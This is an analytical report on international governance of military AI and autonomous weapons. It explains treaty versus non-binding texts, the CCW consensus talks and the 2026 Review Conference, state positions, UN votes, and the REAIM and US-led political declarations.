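# Why some states favor non-binding principles over treaties for military AI

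## Treaties, non-binding texts and the forums where military AI is discussed

For more than a decade, governments at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most of those taking part want a treaty on these weapons. In November 2026 the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Yet all the texts states have produced so far on military uses of artificial intelligence are non-binding, and a small group that includes the United States, Russia and Israel resists binding rules.

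### What makes a text binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states that creates obligations under international law. Conventions, protocols and covenants are all treaties. A non-binding instrument, which diplomats also call "soft law" or a "political commitment", is a text that states endorse without taking on a legal obligation. The difference depends on what the states intend. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, for example, a text is an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, so a purely political promise does not qualify.

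Drafters signal whether they intend a text to be binding through their choice of words. The United States, in an account of its practice for the International Law Commission (the UN body of jurists that works on clarifying international law), reserves "shall", "agree" and "entry into force" for binding texts. *Guidance on Legal Determinations Under the Case-Zablocki Act*, written for staff at the US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, contrasts binding terms such as "shall", "commit", "parties", "treaty" and "protocol" with non-binding ones such as "should", "intend", "participants", "statement" and "arrangement". If a text says that states "shall" keep humans in control of a weapon, it creates a legal duty, and changing "shall" to "should" removes that duty.

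States also join treaties and non-binding texts differently. A state usually takes on a treaty's obligations by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament, and the treaty enters into force only once enough states have done so. A government endorses a non-binding text by announcing that it does. According to the US account, this flexibility is a principal benefit, and the president needs no approval from Congress. For the more significant texts, the administration has to send Congress a copy afterwards and, with some exceptions, publish it.

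Labels can mislead, though. Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, presented the Commission's draft conclusions on the subject, which call for a case-by-case assessment of each text. One of the cases behind that caution is a dispute between Somalia and Kenya over their sea border. It turned partly on a "memorandum of understanding", a title that many governments keep for non-binding texts, and in 2017 the International Court of Justice held that this one was a treaty. Under the draft, a clause in which the participants declare a text non-binding is "normally sufficient" to settle its status. Normally, because a text can contradict itself: the committee discussed the example of one that disclaims legal force and then provides for the settlement of disputes. (Even the name of the category is in dispute. The Commission calls these texts "non-legally binding international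 agreements". The United States asked it to drop "agreement", on the ground that the word is one of the few tools drafters have for marking a text as binding. The committee kept it.)

A state that violates a treaty breaks international law. Other parties can demand that it stop and repair the damage, can within limits withhold what they owe it, and can go to court if both sides have accepted a court's jurisdiction. A state that ignores a non-binding text faces only political consequences. It may lose trust, standing or a partner's cooperation, which can hurt much more than an unenforceable legal claim.

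Non-binding texts can still have legal consequences. According to Fife, the committee wrote that such an agreement does not "as such" create rights or obligations, and it included "as such" to leave room for indirect effects. For instance, states may treat a non-binding text as evidence of how they read a treaty that already binds them. This matters for military AI because treaties on the conduct of war already exist, and much of the argument is about how to read them.

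### Obligation, precision, delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) describes international rules along three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the states concerned. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what it requires, authorizes or forbids. Delegation means that states have given third parties, such as a court, authority to interpret and apply the rule. A text can score high on one and low on the others, so a binding text may be vague or lack any outside body to interpret and apply it.

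A non-binding text can be more precise than a treaty. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, a 1985 treaty, centers on a duty to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to damage the ozone layer. It sets no figure or date for cutting any chemical, so a government could do very little and still comply. The Montreal Protocol added figures two years later. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which 35 states signed and deliberately kept from being a treaty, asks them to notify one another 21 days ahead of military maneuvers involving more than 25,000 troops. Any signatory could tell whether another had complied.

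Whether an agreement is binding also doesn't determine how well it can be verified or enforced. The Stockholm Document of 1986, a non-binding successor to the Helsinki maneuver rules, let states inspect one another's exercises on demand, while the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a treaty with no inspection system. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles was binding and precise, and provided for on-site inspections. But when the United States concluded that Russia had broken it, no court or agency could compel compliance, and the United States withdrew in 2019. The three-part scheme doesn't fully account for this treaty's inspections, because American and Soviet inspectors checked each other without a third party, which gave the treaty a lot of verification and almost no delegation.

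The difficulty of verification cannot by itself explain why some states prefer non-binding principles to a treaty on military AI. A common objection to such a treaty is that nobody could verify it, which may be correct, but a non-binding text with the same limits would be just as hard to check. The objection needs a further premise, for example that a government that takes legal duties seriously loses more when a rival secretly violates them.

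*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) applies the term "soft law" to any weakening of obligation, precision or delegation. By that definition the ozone convention is soft law, even though it is a treaty. Diplomats who discuss military AI mostly use the term for texts that create no legal obligation. The paper also argues that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms, in many fields and for ordinary reasons. A preference for non-binding texts therefore needs no explanation specific to AI, although the strength of the resistance to a treaty on autonomous weapons might need one.

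### Autonomous weapons and military AI

*Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the common description of an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The Harpy, an Israeli drone with a built-in warhead, is a clear example. It circles over an area until its sensor detects a type of radar signal it can recognize, then dives on the source. A person chooses when and where to launch it, but not which radar it attacks.

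States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. In the expert group that has led the UN talks since 2017, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insist on the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems" because the group's mandate uses the word "lethal". Most states want to delete the word, arguing that killing is an effect of how someone uses a weapon and that the word could create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. States also disagree over the verb "identify". India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only systems that identify, select and engage targets, because a wider one might include guided missiles. Most others, including the United Kingdom and Switzerland, answer that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Bruun and colleagues see vested interests behind both disputes, because each government has a view on which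 weapons a future instrument should not cover.

Military AI is a much wider field than autonomous weapons and covers any military use of AI. The uses governments listed for a 2025 UN report include intelligence and surveillance, cyber defense, logistics and training. Project Maven, an American program that began in 2017, is a typical example. Its software marks vehicles and buildings in drone video, and human analysts decide what to do about them, so it is military AI but not an autonomous weapon.

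The difference between autonomous weapons and other military AI can be small. Suppose software proposes targets faster than an officer can examine them. The system falls outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon because a person still approves each strike, but that approval may be little more than a formality. The same UN report lists the shrinking time for targeting decisions among the main challenges of military AI. A treaty on autonomous weapons could fail to address this problem.

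International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons and other military AI. It requires attackers to distinguish combatants from civilians, to avoid attacks they expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage, and to take precautions to spare civilians. The expert group has agreed by consensus that this law applies to lethal autonomous weapons, and that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". AI that supports targeting falls under the same rules because they govern the attack, whatever tools the attacker used to plan it. Software that orders spare parts will seldom raise questions under these rules. States dispute whether the rules are enough and what exactly they require of a commander who relies on AI in an attack.

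### How the forums decide

The talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention itself contains general provisions, and five separate protocols restrict particular weapons. Each protocol is a treaty in its own right and binds only the states that have accepted it. A state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins. The fourth protocol, from 1995, bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. A state must give a year's notice to leave, and if it is at war when the year runs out, its obligations continue until the war ends. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have a sixth protocol in mind.

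States that want a treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) need every other party to let it pass, because the parties decide by consensus. Consensus is weaker than unanimity, since a state with doubts can stay silent, but any state can block a decision by objecting. This affected the expert group's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which told it to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". States that wanted a treaty and those that did not could agree to keep working only by leaving open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The consensus rule also affected the text passed at the CCW's conference in November 2026. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", and the final text used "elaborate" instead.

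A protocol would bind the United States and Russia only if they ratified it, so they could let other states write one and stay out. That they still object suggests they expect a treaty to affect them anyway, perhaps through allies that join it or by changing what other governments regard as acceptable. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, an analysis of these forums, gives a simpler reason for the appeal of consensus, which is that it lets states easily prevent any outcome that goes against their interests. According to the analysis, this is why many major military powers want the subject to stay in the CCW. Russia has applied the same preference to military AI as a whole, proposing that the talks take place in the UN Disarmament Commission, which includes every UN member and also works by consensus.

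The UN General Assembly adopts most resolutions by simple majority, though the UN Charter requires two thirds on questions it classes as important. In December 2025 the Assembly adopted a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and another on AI in the military domain by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against both but could not block them. But the Assembly can only recommend, so a state breaks no law by ignoring the autonomous weapons resolution, which calls on the CCW's parties to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations".

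The UN General Assembly can adopt a treaty that a consensus-based conference has failed to agree on. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the conference that had negotiated it, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by a large majority. States can also negotiate a treaty outside the UN, as supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions did for their treaties of 1997 and 2008. Both routes stop objecting states from blocking a treaty, but neither gets those states to join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munition treaties.

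Summits work by invitation. The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which have met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. The Dutch wanted to widen the discussion beyond autonomous weapons and include companies and researchers as well as governments. Russia was not invited because of its invasion of Ukraine, and has called the process "destructive". The US-led Political Declaration of 2023 on responsible military use of AI works similarly, with its backers publishing a text that other governments can choose to endorse. No state has a veto, because the others can endorse a text without it. Refusing also has few consequences. A government that opposes a treaty has no duty to support the non-binding alternative, and in 2026 the United States declined both.

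Bilateral statements are the smallest of these formats. Two governments agree on a few sentences and publish them, as the American and Chinese presidents did in November 2024 on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Such statements are quick to produce because only two governments have to approve the wording. Other states have no part in drafting them and cannot sign them.

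## Where states stand in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

Governments in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons have to decide whether the law of armed conflict needs new rules, whether to start negotiating now, and whether the resulting text must be legally binding. A government can answer each question separately. Norway wants to start negotiating a treaty now but would also let the same talks produce guidelines. Singapore hopes for binding rules too, but warns against a premature treaty. A state can vote for negotiations without committing to a legal form for the result.

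The best single record of these positions is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting on 8 September 2026. Parties to the CCW met that day to prepare for the convention's Seventh Review Conference in November. The expert group had finished its report four days earlier, and delegates explained what they wanted to happen next. The transcript garbles some names, but the positions are clear.

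### Governments that see no need for new law

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for more restrictions or prohibitions. Russia accepts that humans should control these weapons but wants each state to choose its own methods. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia and the United States both prefer voluntary guidelines to a protocol. At the meeting, however, Russia did not ask for non-binding principles, only for the expert group to continue as "a forum for discussions".

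The United States delegate praised the expert group for agreeing on a "characterization" of autonomous weapons (the group's word for a working definition) and on how human judgment and control help armies comply with the law. The United States thinks the next step should be to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons and which measures help states follow them. The delegate said this would take "almost certainly a multi-year mandate", with more sessions each year, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The delegate twice mentioned developing "an instrument" without specifying its legal form. At the Review Conference two months later, the United States was more explicit and favored voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, according to Jurist.

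The US preference for non-binding principles is older than the present administration. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom proposed "Principles and Good Practices" to the expert group. *Documents from the 2022 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, compiled by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament program of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, lists the proposal among that year's papers. Russia's record in these talks suggests that it would prefer no text at all.

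Israel said little in September. It called the CCW the right forum, stressed that the group's report did not prejudge the nature of any instrument, and offered to continue the discussion.

India in effect opposes starting negotiations now, though it left the legal form of any outcome open. Its delegate asked for a mandate that would let the group "continue deliberations" and give states a place to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. India also warned against stigmatizing new technologies and against creating a parallel set of rules in another forum. In 2023, it was one of four states that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

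### China's ban on weapons nobody is likely to build

China formally supports a ban and is often listed among the states that do. In April 2018 it called for a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but its proposal would have let states continue developing and producing them.

The definition limits the proposal much further. In a position paper for the expert group that year, China listed five basic characteristics of these weapons. They are lethal, operate without human intervention or control during the whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kill and maim regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets, and learn from their environment in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon must have all five to meet this definition.

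Very few weapons would fall under China's proposed ban. It would exclude the Harpy, an Israeli drone that finds radars and dives into them, because the Harpy attacks a particular kind of target and does not teach itself new functions. It would also exclude any drone with a working abort command, even if the drone chose its targets freely until someone used the command. Armies have little reason to want a weapon that they cannot stop and that attacks indiscriminately, and existing law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China could therefore accept its own ban without giving up anything it is likely to want.

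In 2022 China refined the position by dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have these features, and "acceptable" ones, which remain under human control and which a person can suspend at any time. The proposal differs from the Russian and American positions because it accepts that a binding protocol could prohibit a class of autonomous weapons. But China didn't mention a ban in its short statement of September 2026. It supported the "continuous development of rules" under the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, a position that rarely requires a state to say what it would accept itself.

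### The United Kingdom, France and Germany

The British delegate asked for a new mandate that would build on the report, "command broad support" and keep the discussion grounded in international humanitarian law. The statement mentions neither negotiations nor a binding text.

France and Germany are easy to misplace. Both appear on a working paper that Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted to the CCW's annual meeting on behalf of 44 states. It carried a joint statement that Brazil had first read out two months earlier for 42 countries. As Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts, these states considered the expert group's draft a sufficient basis and were "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". So France and Germany have supported negotiations in writing. (The annual meeting itself hardly discussed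 the paper. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, it lasted 31 minutes, and delegations skipped the general debate.)

Neither France nor Germany has insisted on a treaty. In September 2026 France said the next mandate "could be" one for negotiations, acknowledged that others disagreed, and offered to work toward whatever could win consensus. Germany spoke of "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument and did not use the word "negotiate". In 2017 the two had jointly proposed a political declaration, to which a code of conduct might later be added. They favor negotiating but have left the legal form open, so they can be counted among the states "open to" a treaty but should not be counted among those demanding one.

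Several other governments take positions between the two camps. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but is open to combining binding and political elements. Japan wants rules that "can command consensus". Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles from a group that included Australia, Canada, Estonia and Japan, with prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of" international humanitarian law. Such articles look like a treaty but can restate duties that states already have, so even an agreement to draft articles would not settle whether new law is needed.

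Singapore gave the best argument for waiting. Its delegate said a treaty could hardly be effective if the states most able to build and use these weapons stayed outside it. Supporters of a treaty can reply that waiting for those states lets them set the timetable.

### The states that want a protocol

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama want to start negotiating new, binding law now. In October 2026 they formally proposed that an expert group negotiate a protocol over 25 days of meetings, in three sessions in 2027, and submit a draft that year. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) notes that the proposal named no specific prohibitions. Under the proposal, negotiators would build on the elements that the expert group had agreed in September.

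Their September statements show why they were in a hurry. Austria argued that "another deliberative mandate" would solve none of the issues the group had left open. Brazil called a simple extension unacceptable. Panama doubted that it was worth keeping a group that would only repeat ten years of discussion, and proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days if the mandate stayed the same. The complaint about repetition has some merit, since the vast majority of the 82 countries that met under the CCW in 2018 already wanted it to begin negotiating a binding instrument that November, according to Stop Killer Robots.

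Pakistan belongs with these states, although it was not one of the seven. It repeated its support for a ban at the 2018 meeting, submitted its own elements of an "international legal instrument" to the expert group in 2024, and joined the 2025 statement on negotiations. Many African parties are close to this position. In the expert group's final week, Algeria, speaking for the African parties, and Brazil, speaking for 47 states, supported using the report as a basis for negotiations.

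Ukraine's position is less clear. It was not among the 44 states behind the 2025 paper, and neither were Poland, Romania or the three Baltic states. Fear of Russia alone may not explain their absence, since Finland and Norway, which also border Russia, both signed.

### The General Assembly votes

The UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every year since 2023. The 2026 figures come from its disarmament committee, the First Committee, which votes on drafts before the full Assembly does.

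| Year | Text | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Resolution 78/241 | 152 | 4 | 11 | for | against |
| 2024 | Resolution 79/62 | 166 | 3 | 15 | for | against |
| 2025 | Resolution 80/57 | 164 | 6 | 7 | against | against |
| 2026 | First Committee draft, 29 October | 163 | 5 | 9 | against | against |

The demands in the resolutions grew each year. In 2023 the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views. In 2024 it set up consultations in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to finish their work with a view to future negotiations. The draft of October 2026 called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Support stayed roughly level as the demands grew, and it rose between the two most recent committee votes, from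 156 states in 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to 163.

The United States voted for the first two resolutions under a Democratic administration and against the next two under a Republican one. Israel abstained in 2023 and voted against in 2025 and 2026. The other states voting no in October 2026 were Russia, Belarus and North Korea, an unusual group for the United States to vote with. China abstained in 2023, although it had called for a ban in 2018.

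None of these votes settles the question of legal form. The October draft uses the term "an instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a political declaration.

### Why the totals range from 76 to 163

Campaigners and journalists quote very different numbers for the same cause because the numbers count different things. The largest, 163, is the number of states that voted in October for negotiations on an instrument of unspecified form. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 countries that support a legally binding instrument, so at least 33 of the states that voted yes in October are not on the coalition's list. The 130 must include countries outside the CCW, which has only 128 parties.

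The figure of 98 comes from the same coalition, Stop Killer Robots, halfway through the Review Conference. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents them all as supporters, while Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, which would also fit a country like France. The figure probably leaves out supporters that are not parties to the convention, which would explain much of the gap between 98 and 130.

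By early September, 76 states had backed moving to negotiations, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). A majority of the parties is 65, so supporters of negotiations had a majority before the conference began. By the count Edwards quotes, only about a dozen states oppose a binding treaty.

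### How the expert group's report lost its stricter parts

The expert group spent three years, including 30 days of formal meetings, on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round of comments and called a "rolling text". The group adopted the result on 4 September 2026. That same day, Le Poidevin (2026) still reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt.

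The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organization that promotes the laws of war, had argued against cutting the July draft's prohibitions. It had also described the characterization of autonomous weapons as essential (ICRC, 2026). The characterization survived, but the prohibitions fared worse.

Four days later, delegates listed what had been removed. Brazil said every earlier version of the rolling text had required autonomous weapons to be reliable and predictable and their use to be traceable, and the final one did not. The report also dropped the references to ethics and, to Ireland's regret, the requirement for a new legal review after a system has been modified. Norway regretted the absence of a rule that a human must authorize any material change to a weapon's mission or targets. The report also left out a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons,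 which the ICRC said had found broad support. Brazil pointed out that existing law already prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, so dropping this prohibition went further than refusing new law.

Austria blamed "a few delegations" that had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. It did not name them, but Løvold identifies the United States and Russia as the states that weakened the text. The American delegate called the report a collective success. Some of the work the United States wanted to continue matches the gaps in the text. It said the group had simply needed more time on how existing rules apply and on when states should review modified systems.

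The ICRC described the report that remained as recalling general principles and rules without giving the operational guidance that developers and users of these weapons need. The report does recognize that compliance with the law requires control and human judgment, and it includes measures against bias and other risks. Governments disagreed about whether it kept the two-tier approach, under which states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. France found "clear prohibitions" in the report and a confirmation of the approach, while Cuba complained that the approach was gone.

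The cuts affected the later argument about a treaty. Most of the cut requirements would have added something specific to existing law, while most of the remaining text restates or explains that law. The mandate left the instrument's legal form open, but the group had in effect largely decided whether it would contain new rules. Supporters of a treaty replied that negotiators could restore the cut requirements. Norway, Ireland and the ICRC argued that the open issues belonged in the negotiations.

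### The final night of the Review Conference

Løvold gives the fullest account of the conference, which ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group for international law that criticized the outcome, and his judgments of the participants may reflect that position. His account of the successive drafts is easier to trust, and the final wording he gives matches other reports.

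The conference started with a proposal from Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the committee on autonomous weapons. It gave negotiators 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 to produce a draft protocol, a year more than the seven states wanted. A clear majority backed it early in the week, and a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. But the conference had already lost time because Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Russia had begun disputing procedure in September. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting's opening, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the Russian delegate disputed that civil society groups had an automatic right to speak and accepted their presence only if they made no accusations against states.

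After that the mandate changed as follows.

| Time | What the group would do | What it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's draft, 23 October | negotiate | a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | negotiate | a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | negotiate | a "protocol", then an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but be presumed to be a protocol, then the same without the presumption |
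| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus" | "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, from 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus" | "an instrument" |

The treaty's supporters gave ground on all three questions. By Thursday evening the draft called for a text that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". During Friday night they gave up the guarantee of a binding result, as "protocol" was replaced first by an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and then by an instrument of no stated form. They kept the word "negotiate" longest. Russia reportedly objected to it and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were gone by 3:30 a.m. The conference ended just before 5 a.m., according to a Guardian report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections*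 (2026).

The last concession, removing the verb "elaborate", was larger than it sounds. The word is common in UN treaty-making, and the General Assembly has used it to start work on conventions against organized crime and cybercrime, though in those cases it specified that the result would be a convention. In Geneva the noun naming the result had already been dropped, so "elaborate" was the last sign that states intended more than discussion. In September New Zealand had asked the CCW to move "from discussion and elaboration to negotiation", treating elaboration as a step short of negotiation. At the same meeting, the American delegate had described the work ahead as "elaboration of an instrument".

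As Jurist reports, the adopted mandate runs for 2027 and 2028. The expert group will draft provisions and then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. This goes beyond the previous mandate, which let the group formulate only elements of an instrument. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, saw a "glass half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

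### Preference or veto

A clear majority backed Schialer's draft, and all the later concessions went to the objectors. If the conference had decided by majority, it would very probably have opened negotiations on a protocol. The open-ended mandate is therefore weak evidence of what most states prefer, and it does not show that they have come to favor soft law. In Geneva, states postponed the decision on whether to adopt a non-binding text.

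The veto is only part of the explanation, because the majority could have bypassed it and didn't. Under Article 8 of the convention, any party can propose a protocol, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN Secretary-General has to convene a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the threshold at 65 parties in an August briefing, fewer than the 70 that had already called for negotiations. In September Panama suggested exploring this route, which Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore had included in a paper on the options.

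A conference convened under Article 8 must adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980, so objectors could argue that they would still have a veto at the end. Many supporters of negotiations also want the major military powers to take part. South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but, in the same statement, cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW. Brazil said the convention offered the best path, as long as the goal was not postponed indefinitely. The seventy states that want negotiations would not necessarily all start them over Russian and American objections. Some were willing to accept a weaker mandate to keep those two governments involved. That preference is about who takes part, not whether the rules should be binding.

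The veto also lets states avoid revealing their own positions when another state is more determined to object. The last objections that Løvold reports came from Russia, and delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. If that is true, Russia would have rejected the word "negotiate" however the rest of the sentence was written, and the United States, Israel, India and China never had to show whether any of them would have blocked the 2 a.m. text alone. The question may come up again in 2028, because adopting the instrument as a binding protocol will again need consensus.

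## The non-binding texts: REAIM, the US-led declaration and bilateral statements

The Geneva talks have not yet produced an instrument of any kind. Outside those talks, governments have endorsed four non-binding texts on military AI since 2023, three from the REAIM summits and one drafted by the United States. All four cover military AI as a whole, not only autonomous weapons. A few nuclear powers have also made joint statements, usually one sentence long, about keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

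### The Hague and Seoul

The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, ended with the *Call to Action* (REAIM, 2023), which is addressed to companies and researchers as well as governments. Most of its 25 points begin with phrases such as "we recognise" or "we see a need". Endorsers agree that AI will affect international security, that nobody can fully foresee how, and that military staff should understand the limits of the systems they use. They "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions. One point warns that adopting AI too early risks accidents and that adopting it too late risks "a military disadvantage". The closest the text comes to giving individual governments a task is inviting them to "develop national frameworks, strategies and principles", so a government could endorse it without changing anything its armed forces do.

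Many governments did. GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, counts 57 states behind the text. They included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organizers had not invited. (Other totals circulate. The Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, spoke of more than 60 countries. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, gives more than 50.)

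The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed text. REAIM's *Blueprint for Action* (2024) lists the uses that deserve most attention, including AI-enabled weapons, software that supports combat decisions, and AI in cyber operations. Its principles include that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and that people should keep "appropriate" involvement in the use of force. A commentary by RSIS (2025) identified three points as potentially important for future norms: human control over nuclear weapons, legal reviews, and rules for the data that military AI depends on.

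The Blueprint still leaves governments a lot of freedom. The verb "commit" introduces three of its 20 points, each time for a commitment to keep talking or to help other countries build expertise. Endorsers only "encourage" the development of procedures for legal reviews. They also agree that work on responsible AI should not "hamper" research and innovation.

The South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024) reports that 61 states supported the Blueprint and that more than 90 sent representatives. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024) lists the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine among the supporters. China sent a delegation and took part in the ministerial meeting but chose not to support the text. The text includes a clause on nuclear weapons, but the principle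 of human control was probably not the obstacle, because Xi Jinping agreed to a narrower statement on the same subject with Joe Biden two months later.

### The Political Declaration

The United States presented its own text at the 2023 summit in The Hague, revised it with other governments, and opened the final version for endorsement that November. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reprints the text with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the Declaration, so the commentary is more useful for understanding the drafters' intentions than for identifying omissions.

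The Declaration has ten measures, all phrased as things states "should" do. States should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure they use military AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of "high-consequence applications". Each system should have a well-defined use, and engineers should test it for that use throughout its working life. Operators should be trained well enough that they do not automatically defer to the machine. States should try to minimize unintended bias and should have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that starts to behave in unintended ways. Methods and data should be "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel". Steene and Jenks explain that this measure does not call for audits by anyone outside the defense establishment.

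None of the Declaration's ten measures requires a person to approve an attack. An army could field a drone that chooses its own targets and still satisfy the Declaration if lawyers and senior officials had reviewed it, engineers had tested it for that use, trained staff operated it and someone could deactivate it.

Much of the Declaration was already American policy. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most such systems before development and again before fielding, and Steene and Jenks cite it as an example of the oversight they have in mind. They trace the measure on bias to the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI and note that NATO has nearly the same one. The United States was mostly asking other governments to do what it already did, so the Declaration required little new from Washington. It still has some value, because a country whose defense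 ministry had no process for testing AI would have to do substantial work to adopt these measures.

Endorsing states promise to implement the measures, to announce publicly that they have joined, and to release "appropriate information" about what they have done. Each government decides what is appropriate, and there is no deadline.

The February version of the U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) called on states to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November version does not mention nuclear weapons.

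Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed the US-led declaration. Less than two weeks later, 45 countries had joined the United States, including Australia, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and South Korea, but not China (Wang, *US-led AI declaration responsible military use sees 45 countries join*). The Pentagon's news service put the total at 47 later that month (Vergun, 2023, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*), and the total passed 50 the following year.

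The Declaration was meant to start a regular dialogue in which endorsing states compared how they were putting its measures into practice. According to Just Security, the United States has since suspended its efforts, despite considerable support from like-minded governments. A non-binding text can lapse without any government withdrawing from it if the government that organized the meetings stops doing so.

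### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit, postponed from 2025, was held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Its outcome document, REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), was meant to turn the earlier principles into practice and is the most concrete of the three summits' texts. It says states should keep audit trails, report incidents, and train operators before they use a system in operations. They should consider assessing risks before deploying a system and appointing a "Chief Responsible AI Officer or equivalent". Software that advises commanders "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". States should also share information about their policies and legal reviews, explore visits to one another's facilities, and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The document also mentions the possibility that artificial general intelligence could outpace methods for checking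 that systems are safe.

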